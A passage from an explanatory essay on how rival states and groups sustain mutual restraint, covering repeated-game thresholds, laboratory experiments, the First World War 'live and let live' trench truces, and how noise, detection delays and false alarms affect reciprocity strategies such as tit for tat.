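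Oye thought that states could nearly always expect to keep dealing with each other. He was more doubtful that the stakes would stay the same, which the model also requires. Two governments setting their military budgets every year face much the same choice each time, but a successful surprise attack would change what both sides could do afterwards. A single large prize, like the one China saw in Korea, raises the threshold steeply, as the last row of the table shows. Taking the prize may also weaken the victim's ability to retaliate, so that the violator's payoff never falls to P.

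In the standard model, restraint fails if both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can respond to a violation in that round, so both sides violate. Since both expect this, restraint in the round before gains them nothing, so they violate then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye considered this a minor problem for states, because governments don't generally know when their last dealing will be. But he expected political leaders in their final term to discount the future more heavily than leaders who hope for re-election.

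Restraint can survive a fixed end if the rivals have something else to lose. In his lecture notes, Myerson has two players meet once in a prisoner's dilemma and then once in his game of friendliness and aggression. A player who violates in the first game gains 2 but loses 3 if that turns the second game from friendly to hostile, so both hold back. Linkage between states works the same way. In Oye's example, a government fears that a rival will devalue its currency, which can do damage only once, and threatens to respond in their continuing trade relations. Rivals can also divide a single tempting exchange into many small ones, as when a buyer pays for oil by the shipment instead of all at once.

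These threats work only if each side can detect the other's violations. Axelrod argued that arms control agreements could be stable only if each side could detect violations before they added up to a decisive gain. A violator who goes undetected may collect T several times before retaliation reduces its payoff to P. States may also disagree about what counts as a violation. Oye noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas of what would break their 1972 agreement on the principles of détente. Even when a violation is clear, a government may struggle to respond in kind, or to stop responding. Arms suppliers, for example, resist the cancellation of a weapon even after a rival state has cancelled its own.

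Restraint is harder to sustain with more players. If nine states in ten were patient enough to keep to a limit, two states picked at random would both be patient 81 per cent of the time, but ten would all be patient only 35 per cent. Punishment also becomes less precise. In Oye's example, one confession among 20 prisoners could convict them all, and if the others respond by confessing next time, they hurt each other as much as the culprit. He thought the alliances of 1914 had this defect, since retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of models of large groups, Wolitzky (2022) likewise stresses what people know about each other and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

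Institutions can help by defining what counts as a violation. NATO members and Japan kept a common list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union, so each knew which sales would break the embargo and which it could ignore. According to Oye, Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in the same collection's closing essay that states had done best by combining reciprocity with such institutions. But a single willing supplier could still defeat the embargo.

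### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can set δ by letting a random draw decide after each round whether the game continues. If it continues 75 per cent of the time, δ is 0.75. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices.

In one of the earliest experiments, in 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised δ from 0.105 to 0.895, but the share of people who held back in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. Their subjects played just one repeated game at each setting. Later experimenters let people play many games, each with a new partner, and found a much larger effect. For the standard payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette's statistical estimates imply that roughly these shares of people hold back in the first round of a match:

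| δ | First match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 75% |

Beginners barely responded to δ, while experienced players responded strongly. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that restraint fell to low levels as people gained experience when the payoffs and δ ruled it out as an equilibrium.

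Passing the threshold did not guarantee restraint. By the seventh match in the pooled data, 49 per cent of people held back where restraint could be an equilibrium, against 14 per cent where it could not. Results above the threshold varied widely. In three experiments with a δ of 0.875, well above the threshold in each, 86 per cent of people held back in one and no more than 35 per cent in the other two.

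Part of the difference lies in S, which does not appear in the threshold for permanent punishment. That calculation assumes the other player will start by holding back. A player who is unsure must also consider the cost of being the only one to do so. Suppose the other player is equally likely to be a permanent punisher or a constant violator. With the standard payoffs, starting with restraint is then the better bet only if δ is at least 0.6. In general, the threshold is

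δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The confidence a player needs falls quickly as δ rises. At 0.55, a player must see a 69 per cent chance that the other will reciprocate, but at 0.9, 6 per cent is enough. People in the experiments behaved roughly as if they made this calculation. By the fifteenth match, 63 per cent held back where restraint passed the fifty-fifty test, and 20 per cent where it failed. Rates of restraint were high only where it passed the test comfortably.

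Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to open with restraint towards a new partner if their previous partner had done so. Most players' behaviour fitted one of three strategies: constant violation, permanent punishment or tit for tat. Very few held back unconditionally. Most of those who held back were prepared to stop, which supports the theory's account of why restraint lasts.

It is uncertain how far this applies to governments. Students in a laboratory can learn from a dozen short relationships, each with a fresh start, while two great powers have one long relationship and a history of grievances. That makes the powers more like players in their first match, when a longer future made little difference. Governments can learn from advisers and historical precedents, but no experiment tests whether these are a good substitute for playing many matches.

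### Holding out for a better limit

Laboratory players also know exactly what counts as restraint, whereas states must first agree on it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that a long future makes that agreement harder to reach. If a deal will last for decades, so will the advantage of getting better terms, and each side has more reason to wait for the other to give way.

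In his model, two states choose between two deals, and neither gets any benefit until one of them concedes. State 1 values its preferred deal at x and the other deal at y, while state 2 values them at 1 − x and 1 − y. Going without a deal costs the states c₁ and c₂ a year, and both discount the future at a yearly rate r, which is low when δ is high. Where delay occurs, the expected wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

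As r approaches zero, the average wait grows without limit. In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10 per cent, which gives an average wait of one year. If the states became more patient and r fell to 5 per cent, the average wait would double to two years.

Fearon thought the early Cold War fitted this pattern. Both superpowers expected to face each other for a long time and found the arms race expensive, yet they did not limit it. In 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up for ever. He concluded that America's greater military potential was a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles was waiting for the other side to give way. Difficulties with verification were also an obstacle, but Fearon considered them the lesser one.

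Fearon acknowledged that the model is limited because it allows the states only two possible deals. In some models where states can propose compromises, they agree at once. He added that focal points might speed up agreement. If only one version of a limit is obvious to both sides, neither has much to gain by holding out for another.

Still, the objection weakens one of Schelling's results. His volunteers gave way to a focal point that favoured the other player, but they had only one guess. A state that expects to live with a limit for 30 years loses a little every year if the limit favours its rival, so resisting for a year or two can be worthwhile. Fearon's model also implies that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has less to lose by breaking them.

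### Fear of the rival's share

A rival's larger share may also matter because the rival could later use its advantage against the other side. A state that fears this may refuse an arrangement even if it would benefit both. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this concern central to a long debate in his field.

Such a fear can raise the threshold considerably. For the government in the earlier example, which subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, the δ needed for restraint to pay rises from 0.5 to 0.78 under permanent punishment and from 0.67 to 0.88 under tit for tat. A government that cares only about being ahead would need a δ of 1.

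Fearon replied that the evidence for this was thin. Grieco and others had shown the United States, Europe and Japan bargaining hard over trade, but had found little sign that the governments feared military threats or economic extortion from each other. Wanting a bigger share is common in any negotiation and does not make a deal impossible. Fearon and Duncan Snidal, another critic of the argument, also asked why states could not divide the gains in a way that left the balance of power unchanged. Grieco answered that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the problem away.

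Trade between allies is a poor test of the argument, and Fearon accepted that the argument could hold where one round of dealing shifts the balance of power for the next. Robert Powell and Fearon have each built formal models of such cases. Tit for tat may fail in these cases because the side that has fallen behind can no longer retaliate effectively. Gains are also easier to divide in a negotiation than in a tacit arrangement. Negotiators can offer a concession on trade to make up for an unequal limit on missiles, but rivals who only watch each other's conduct have few ways to compensate the side that gains less.

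## What kept parts of the Western Front quiet, and what ended it?

In the First World War, many soldiers made little effort to kill the enemy, despite orders to do so. A British staff officer touring the trenches was astonished to see German soldiers walking about within rifle range while the British troops opposite ignored them. He decided to stop this once his own troops took over. The troops called the arrangement "live and let live". It has become the standard example of reciprocity between enemies, largely because Axelrod gave it a chapter in *The Evolution of Cooperation*.

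Axelrod took his facts from the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, whose *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980) drew on diaries, letters, memoirs and conversations with veterans. Ashworth found material from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, averaging more than three sources for each, and a smaller amount from French and German troops. Soldiers had good reason to keep truces out of official reports, so private papers are the natural place to look for them. But they are a poor guide to how common truces were, because they come only from the men who chose to write.

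Ashworth used regimental and other archives to estimate that truces existed about a quarter of the time, according to Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*. *Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier* (2013) gives the results of his earlier study, which followed two battalions from 1915 to 1918. Outside major offensives, between 35 and 50 per cent of front-line sectors were quiet and 20 to 25 per cent were active, while the evidence on the rest was inconclusive. Quiet fronts were common but probably not the normal state of the line.

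### How the truces began

When the war began in August 1914, the armies were on the move and losses were very heavy. Truces appeared once the front stopped moving and the same men faced each other day after day. Some of the earliest seem to have begun with meals. In November 1914, a non-commissioned officer noted that his unit's rations came up after dark and supposed that the enemy was fetching its own at the same time. After a couple of quiet nights, the ration parties grew careless and walked back laughing and talking.

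About 100,000 British and German soldiers stopped fighting at Christmas 1914, the political scientist Yvonne Chiu writes in *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* (Institute for Advanced Study). In the following months, some units arranged truces by shouting or signalling. In one part of the line, both sides set aside eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and their snipers did not fire at certain places marked with a flag.

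Bad weather could start a truce without the two sides talking. Heavy rain made a serious attack almost impossible, so both sides stopped shooting, and sometimes neither resumed when the rain ended. Rain worked as a focal point, as mealtimes and flags did, because neither side could miss it.

Commanders easily suppressed the open truces by court-martialling several soldiers and punishing whole battalions, and spoken arrangements became rare. Unspoken truces lasted longer because each side could see that the other had the same needs. In the summer of 1915, one soldier remarked that it would be easy to shell the road behind the enemy's trenches, which must have been crowded with ration wagons and water carts, but that an enemy who could not get his rations would stop the British from getting theirs. Once such a truce was established, it could spread to more hours of the day, and units in neighbouring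 sectors could copy it.

### Firing to miss

Headquarters wanted to hear shooting, so soldiers often fired at times and places the enemy could predict. A German soldier recalled an "evening gun" that the British fired at seven o'clock, always at the same target and so punctually that he could have set his watch by it. A few of his curious comrades used to crawl out beforehand to see the shell burst. A British officer, Colonel Jones, would work out the German gunners' timetable within a day or two of arriving. He then alarmed visiting staff officers by walking towards spots under fire, knowing that the shelling would stop before he got there. In another sector, where forward trenches lay less than ten yards apart, a French soldier with orders to throw bombs at night would agree with his German "comrade" to throw them to the left and right of the trench.

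All this sounded like aggression to a general some miles away, but the men opposite knew the routine and took it as a sign that the truce still held.

Soldiers also deliberately showed that they could do harm if they wanted to. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it, and gunners occasionally fired a few accurate shots. Without such displays, the other side might have mistaken restraint for weakness or bad aim.

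When one side went too far, the other often retaliated two or three times over. A British officer wrote that neither side fired on the other's working parties at night. Rifle grenades could kill eight or nine men in a trench, and his men used them only when the Germans became "particularly noisy", because the Germans fired back three for every one.

In the repeated game, heavier retaliation can deter a less patient opponent. With the standard payoffs, answering each violation with two rounds of retaliation works if the other side's δ is at least 1/2, compared with 2/3 for tit for tat, and relations can still recover. But if both sides answered three for one, a single grenade would escalate to three, then nine, then 27. Axelrod thought this seldom happened because the side that started it probably let the reply pass, and because many shots missed.

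### Neighbours, reliefs and gunners

In Axelrod's account, the player is usually the battalion. It had about 1,000 men, half of them in the front line at any one time, and it faced parts of up to three enemy battalions across 100 to 400 yards of no man's land. A battalion held a long enough stretch of the front that the enemy could blame it for attacks from that stretch. It was also small enough that most of its men knew each other by sight, which made it easier to restrain anyone who wanted to start a fight.

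About every eight days, the battalion changed places with another resting behind it. This could have ended the truces, since men on their last day in the line could attack without facing the retaliation. But the departing men explained the local understandings to their replacements. Sometimes an old hand only had to tell a newcomer that "Mr. Bosche ain't a bad fellow" and would leave him alone if he did the same. The departing men presumably had a selfish reason as well, because they could expect to return to the same trenches before long.

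The artillery was harder to bring into the truces. Gunners were much less exposed to retaliation than the infantry, so they could break a truce and leave the infantry to suffer the response. The infantry therefore tried to win them over. A German gunner recorded that the infantry gave his unit any delicacies they could spare. British infantrymen would tell a newly arrived forward observer, who directed the guns from the front line, that they hoped he was not going to start trouble.

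Infantrymen also had an indirect way to stop enemy shelling, which Northcott and Alexandrova take from Ashworth's book and Axelrod leaves out. When enemy guns opened fire, the infantry persuaded their own gunners to shell the opposing infantry, who would then press their own artillery to stop. This worked better than firing at the enemy guns, which were hard to hit. It punished men who had not broken the truce but had influence over those who had.

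Long truces also changed how the soldiers felt about each other. British troops and Germans from Saxony were once standing on their parapets when a salvo arrived but did no damage. The British swore at the Germans until one German climbed back up to apologise and blame "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod saw real regret in this, as well as a wish to avoid reprisals. He suggested that experiencing restraint had made each side value it more, which in the model means a higher R.

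### Why raids ended it

The British, French and German high commands all wanted to stop the truces. They feared for their men's morale and believed only constant attack would win the war. But between major battles, they could not easily tell who was shooting to kill. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent headquarters a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land.

Raids were much harder to fake. Between ten and 200 men would attack an enemy trench with orders to kill or capture the soldiers in it. Headquarters could check that a raid had taken place, because it produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. The two sides could not stage one together, because they could not trade live soldiers or corpses. Ashworth mentions a soldier's fictional short story about a way round this. The British visit the German trench and offer money and a stray dog for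 a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse, but they offer the body of a man who has just died if the British will call off the raid and bury him decently.

After a raid, the raiders did not know when or where the enemy would retaliate, and the men they had raided did not know whether another attack would follow. Headquarters could also decide how large the retaliation would be, so the men at the front could no longer let a quarrel die down, and many who had lost friends no longer wanted to. According to Axelrod, the British command destroyed the truces unintentionally. It wanted to show the French that it was doing its share, and it expected raids to raise morale and kill more Germans than British.

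This is the best evidence in Axelrod's chapter for his theory that restraint depends on each unit's freedom to answer the other in kind, because restraint collapsed when headquarters took that freedom away. But raids were not the only cause. Northcott and Alexandrova note that tunnelling under enemy trenches also disrupted truces, and that many broke down because of friction between front-line infantry and other troops in the same army.

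Raids also cannot explain why most of the front was not in a truce even before they became frequent. Ashworth argued that elite units had different attitudes and incentives from ordinary units, and that truces occurred overwhelmingly between ordinary units. Both kinds of unit faced an enemy who would still be there the next day, so repeated interaction alone cannot explain the difference.

### Did the soldiers face a prisoner's dilemma?

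Axelrod argued that they did. Headquarters might order a major battle in any sector, and a unit would be more likely to survive it if the enemy opposite was weaker. Each unit therefore gained in the short run by doing damage, whether or not the enemy was shooting. Both still preferred a quiet front to an exchange of fire that weakened them equally. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, accepted this reading.

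The political scientist Joanne Gowa objected to Axelrod's account in her review, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), quoting Ashworth's remark that soldiers improved their chances of survival by restricting aggression. The statistician Andrew Gelman later made the same objection and credited her with making it first. In *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science* (2005), he argued that shooting put a soldier at risk whether or not the other side was shooting. A man who fired made himself a target, he explained in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner’s Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005). If soldiers had no short-term reason to fire, their restraint needs no special explanation, and the puzzle is why they fought at all. Gelman argued in a post for Good Authority that commanders had to manipulate the situation to make them fight. He added that he had no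 special knowledge of the war and had relied on the same book as Axelrod.

Much depends on this, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. It uses the standard payoffs with two changes. Firing exposes the shooter to a risk that lowers the shooter's payoff by 3 points, and headquarters may punish a unit for not firing.

| Situation | T | R | P | S | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing carries no extra risk | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
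| Firing costs 3 in risk | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Holding back is better whatever the enemy does |
| As above, and not firing costs 4 in punishment | 2 | −1 | −2 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma again |
| As above, but not firing costs 6 | 2 | −3 | −2 | −6 | Both units prefer fighting to a truce |

Gelman's soldiers are in the second row. If headquarters punishes them for inaction, they move to the third row, where restraint does depend on reciprocity. Harmless shelling at fixed hours moves them back to the second, because it satisfies headquarters and gives the enemy no reason to retaliate. Raids move them to the fourth row. So if Gelman is right about commanders, the dilemma he denied may return.

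The two sides also analyze different players, the battalion and the individual rifleman. Weakening the enemy would help all 1,000 men of a battalion in a later battle, but the man who fired would take the risk himself. A battalion could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if none of its riflemen wanted to shoot.

One reader of Gelman's blog objected that he had ignored repetition, and that in a single encounter a soldier would do best to shoot the enemy and go home. The reply, in the comments on *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years*, was that even then a soldier would have no personal incentive to risk his life by shooting. But much of that risk came from enemies who would shoot back. If return fire counts as part of the same round, shooting was a bad idea from the start; if it counts as the next round, it is the retaliation in Axelrod's theory. The passage that Gowa quotes from Ashworth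 does not settle the disagreement either, which is over whether a soldier gained by shooting at an enemy who was holding back. The passage concerns fire in both directions, which everyone agrees was more dangerous than a mutual truce.

Artillery is a better test of whether fear of later retaliation kept the front quiet, because gunners ran little risk by firing. The infantry had to placate the gunners, which suggests that immediate danger did much to keep riflemen quiet. Yet the guns often spared the ration roads, which would have been easy to shell. The soldier who remarked on this in 1915 thought the gunners held back because the enemy would later retaliate, though this is only one man's view.

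### Was it tit for tat?

Even if the soldiers faced a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they do not seem to have played tit for tat. In *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, the sociologist Seiyama (2018) pointed out that if both sides played tit for tat, neither should attack first, and any attack that did happen should set off endless retaliation. In the trenches, snipers and gunners attacked from time to time, and the reprisals usually stopped.

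Seiyama argued that when accidental attacks occur and the future matters enough, soldiers do better with a more tolerant version of tit for tat, or with one in which the side at fault accepts its punishment. He also stressed what each act communicated. On this view, a reprisal partly signals where the limit lies, and the other side can accept that signal without retaliating.

Northcott and Alexandrova add that retaliating three for one is not tit for tat. Axelrod did not recommend it either, and wrote in the same 1984 book that restraint would often be more stable if the response were slightly smaller than the provocation.

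The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the prisoner's dilemma does not explain the truces and was no help in understanding them. Soldiers' letters show that they understood reciprocity, and Ashworth's history had already explained why truces began, lasted and failed. This conclusion seems too severe, because the model helps to separate the conditions that mattered, such as the long contact between units and their freedom to choose a reply. But the two philosophers are right that it did not predict where the truces would appear.

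In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) says that he meant the Western Front example as an illustration and did not expect it to convince anyone, because he had picked it out of a huge number of historical events. Many readers found it compelling anyway. He also replies to three criticisms of his work, which concern misunderstandings, the large number of possible equilibria and a rival strategy, and concludes that his basic arguments remain intact. The objection about the soldiers' payoffs is not one of the three.

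There is strong evidence that soldiers on many quiet fronts held back as long as the enemy did and hit back when he didn't, and this evidence does not depend on any table of payoffs. It is much less certain that the soldiers, especially the riflemen, were resisting a temptation to shoot. Axelrod chose the case because it fitted his theory, so the case can show that reciprocity between enemies is possible, but not that it is common.

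### When the governments are against it

The soldiers kept these truces in defiance of their own governments. 1914-1918-online's *Christmas truce* describes their fraternisation as a form of disobedience. The Allied commanders were fighting a war of attrition and expected Germany to run out of men first, so they counted equal losses as a gain and preferred mutual fighting to mutual restraint. The Western Front is therefore an example of restraint between small groups, which their states tried to stop, rather than restraint between states.

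The truces suggest that restraint between states may depend on who would suffer retaliation. The infantry, who would suffer it, wanted quiet, but generals who were safe from it ordered raids. A government may likewise find restraint unattractive if the officials who decide on an attack lose nothing when the other side responds. Gowa compared the truces to some arms races. If powerful groups at home want more weapons whatever the rival does, reciprocity towards the rival may not end the race.

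If a government ordered restraint, it could enforce it through the same courts martial that could punish soldiers for keeping a truce. States have agreed on rules of this kind, such as those protecting medics and prisoners of war. But Chiu writes that combatants deliberately violate such rules more often than they obey them, and calls the trenches an unusually favourable setting for cooperation. Soldiers there could see or hear a violation as it happened, knew which stretch of trench it had come from, and could respond within minutes.

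## What happens when violations are hidden, found late or blamed on the wrong state?

Governments seldom have the soldiers' advantages. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, its Defense Department discovered that intruders were taking sensitive data from military computer networks. The attacks came from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. Washington even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts this case and that of Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage by their own people until European researchers found the worm.

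The thresholds so far assume that each side sees every violation immediately and knows who committed it. Noise, meaning errors in making or observing a move, can start a quarrel that neither side wanted. A detection lag, the time a victim takes to discover a violation, lets the violator profit for longer. The victim can also make a mistake in attribution, the process of establishing who carried out a hidden act, and punish the wrong state.

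### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

A state may break a limit, or wrongly believe that another state has broken one, for many reasons. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. A government with a control problem may break a limit because one of its agencies ignored an order.

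Suppose that A and B both play tit for tat and have held back for years, and then A violates by mistake.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Violates by mistake | Holds back | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Holds back | Violates | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Violates | Holds back | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Holds back | Violates | 0, 5 |

This alternating retaliation earns them an average of 2.5 each instead of 3. Only another mistake can end the cycle, and it is as likely to start mutual violation as to restore restraint. If mistakes keep happening at a steady rate, the pair will eventually spend a quarter of its time in each of the four cells of the payoff table. Each player's long-run average is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both chose every move by tossing a coin.

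A lower error rate only delays this result. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the expected payoff is about 2.58 by the fiftieth round and 2.27 by the two-hundredth. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit for tat deteriorates drastically even when noise is arbitrarily low.

### Generosity and contrition

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. A player using generous tit for tat holds back after restraint, as before, but also lets a fraction *g* of violations pass. The fraction must not be so large that violations become worthwhile. An opponent who violates once and then behaves gains T − R immediately and, with probability 1 − *g*, loses R − S in the next round. If the opponent is very patient, the violation does not pay as long as

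*g* ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

which is 1/3 with the standard payoffs. A player who forgives one violation in three will, on average, see two retaliations after a mistake before restraint resumes. Less patient opponents need stricter treatment. At a δ of 0.9 the limit on *g* is about 26 per cent, and at 2/3 it is zero.

The table shows the advantages and disadvantages of each level of forgiveness. The second column is based on one move in a hundred going wrong, while the last two leave out errors.

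| Share of violations forgiven | Average for two such players | Average for a constant violator facing one | δ needed to deter a single violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| One in ten | 2.91 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| One in four | 2.96 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| One in three | 2.97 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| One in two | 2.98 | 3.00 | No δ is enough |

When errors are this rare, a little forgiveness brings most of the benefit. A player who forgives one violation in three gains very little over one who forgives one in ten, and is much easier to exploit. More forgiveness is worth the added risk of exploitation when errors are common. If one move in ten goes wrong, two players who forgive one violation in ten average 2.52, and two who forgive one in three average 2.74.

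Forgiveness must also be unpredictable. A rival that knows which violations will go unanswered can confine itself to those.

Under contrite tit for tat, a player who has violated by mistake accepts one round of retaliation and does not answer it. In the example above, A and B would both hold back in round 4. Each would have received 5 over the two bad rounds instead of 6, and the retaliation would be over. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared contrition with generosity using tournaments, simulations and theory. It found that generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but that contrite tit for tat was even better at restoring restraint quickly against players that had.

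Contrition works only if the side at fault knows it is at fault. Suppose A has done nothing, but B thinks it saw a violation. B retaliates, A sees an unprovoked attack and answers it, and B takes that answer for a new offence. The two then take turns retaliating, as ordinary tit-for-tat players would. States that learn of each other's conduct through intelligence reports probably make this kind of mistake at least as often as they commit accidental violations, and only generosity helps with it.

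Wu and Axelrod also examined Pavlov, a strategy that changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. After a single mistake, two Pavlov players both violate once and then both return to restraint. But Pavlov responds poorly to a constant violator, because it switches to restraint after every round of mutual violation. The violator gets 5 and 1 in turn and averages 3, as much as it would from mutual restraint.

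### How people respond to errors

Noise also damages strict reciprocity between people. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) found that errors reduced cooperation with a partner who played tit for tat, and that generosity helped.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) let 384 people recruited at Harvard choose their own strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. In some sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with a probability the players knew. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. The table covers the games with the largest gains from restraint, in which a player who held back lost two points and gave the partner eight.

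| Chance of error | Moves on which players held back | Held back after a partner's first violation | Returned to restraint after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A moderate amount of noise did no measurable harm, apparently because people allowed for it. Many said afterwards that they had assumed a first violation was an error. When errors affected one move in 16, about two-thirds of players fitted a rule of waiting for two or three violations in a row before retaliating. Doubling the error rate did reduce restraint. Camerer and colleagues repeated the study in 2016 and found a significant effect in the same direction, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

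At the higher error rate, nearly a quarter of players violated constantly. In the researchers' simulations, they earned about 29 per cent less than players who waited for two violations in a row. The constant violators almost never tried holding back, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more.

But a player who waits for two violations before responding can be exploited. With the standard payoffs and no errors, an opponent who violates every second round earns 5 and 3 in turn, averaging 4 without provoking a response, while the patient player averages 1.5. Almost nobody in the experiment tried this. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that exploitative strategies did not fit people's intuitions about cooperation, and the best of them would have earned only 0.2 per cent more in these games. An intelligence service with years to study a rival's reactions is more likely than a student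 to find this weakness.

The players also knew the exact error rate and always saw which move their partner ended up making. The experiment is good evidence about accidents, but it does not test what happens when a violation stays secret.

### When discovery takes time

Suppose A begins to violate, and B goes on holding back for *k* rounds before it finds out and stops for ever. A gets T in each of those rounds and P in every round afterwards. Restraint is at least as good for A when

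δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

When *k* is 1, this is the earlier threshold for permanent punishment. The right-hand side is 1/2 with the standard payoffs. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 with six rounds of delay and 0.48 with seven, so the threat works only if B responds within six rounds.

Many secrets have no fixed date of discovery and may come out at any time. If B has a probability *q* of catching A in each round of cheating, restraint pays when

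*q* ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P))

or about 11 per cent at a δ of 0.9. At that rate, A could expect to cheat for nine rounds on average before B caught it, which is longer than the six rounds that a fixed delay allows. An uncertain date deters better because A cannot count on the early rounds being safe, and those are the ones it values most.

| δ | Temptation T | Longest delay that still deters | Lowest chance of discovery per round |
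|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 5 | 2 rounds | 32% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 rounds | 11% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 13 rounds | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 rounds | 39% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 4 rounds | 18% |

These figures depend on favourable assumptions, although they look encouraging because an 11 per cent chance of discovery requires only weak monitoring. B must identify A correctly, never raise a false alarm, and be able and willing to punish A for ever. A's gains must also arrive evenly, because a single large prize, such as a valuable AI model, raises the thresholds.

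Much of the deterrence comes from punishment being permanent. If B means to return to restraint eventually, the punishment must last long enough to cancel what A gained before discovery. At a δ of 0.9, two rounds of mutual violation are enough if B discovers the cheating after one round. B needs five rounds of punishment after a three-round delay, and 21 after a six-round delay. B loses as much as A in each of those rounds, so the later it discovers the cheating, the more tempted it will be to leave it unpunished.

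### Which signs to ignore

A government must often decide whether to respond when it has only a suspicious sign of a violation. Economists first worked out a solution for companies. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) imagined firms that keep prices high by limiting production. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price may fall because a rival has secretly produced more, or because customers are buying less.

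In the model, the firms limit their output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it drops below that, they all compete freely for a fixed number of periods, then limit output again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. The scheme works when the expected loss from that added risk offsets the gain.

Price wars then break out even though nobody cheats. The firms can work out that no rival had reason to overproduce, so they know weak demand caused the fall in prices. They go through with the price war anyway, because each would have a reason to overproduce if the others ignored low prices. Once every firm expects a price war, no firm gains by holding back alone.

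The same method works with the standard payoffs. Let *h* be the chance that a warning sign appears in a round when one side violates, and *f* the chance that it appears when neither does. Both sides see the sign, violate for *m* rounds, then return to restraint. This deters violations if

(1 − δ^m)(*h* − 2*f*) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

False alarms reduce the extra risk that a violator takes on, and they also make restraint less valuable by interrupting it. The table compares four invented rules at a δ of 0.9.

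| Both sides respond to | Chance of response after a violation | Chance of response after none | Shortest punishment that deters | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost any sign | 95% | 45% | None is long enough | 1.00 |
| Most signs | 90% | 20% | 3 rounds | 2.34 |
| Strong signs only | 50% | 2% | 3 rounds | 2.91 |
| Only the most flagrant | 10% | 0% | None is long enough | 1.00 |

Governments that respond only to strong signs of a violation miss half of all violations, yet do much better than those that respond to most signs. A government that responds to almost anything fails to deter violations because they add little to the risk of a quarrel, and violators also have little to fear from one that responds to almost nothing.

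Downs and Rocke (1990) modelled tacit bargaining as a way to slow arms races and maintain arms agreements. For a state trying to do either, the firms' rule would mean tolerating small apparent breaches, answering large ones and then returning to restraint. This can be reconciled with Schelling's argument that even a small breach can destroy a limit if the state distinguishes weak evidence of a breach from a minor breach. Ignoring doubtful signs helps it avoid disputes over breaches that never happened, but ignoring a small, undisputed breach has no such benefit and teaches its rival how much it can take.

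Rivals would find it hard to settle on this rule without discussing it. They would need to know which signs trigger a response and how long it will last. Green and Porter thought that firms could in principle arrive at such a scheme tacitly, but that its complexity made an explicit agreement more natural. The firms in their model also all see the same price, whereas two intelligence services collect their evidence separately. A state that retaliates over evidence its rival has never seen may look like the aggressor.

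### When the wrong state gets the blame

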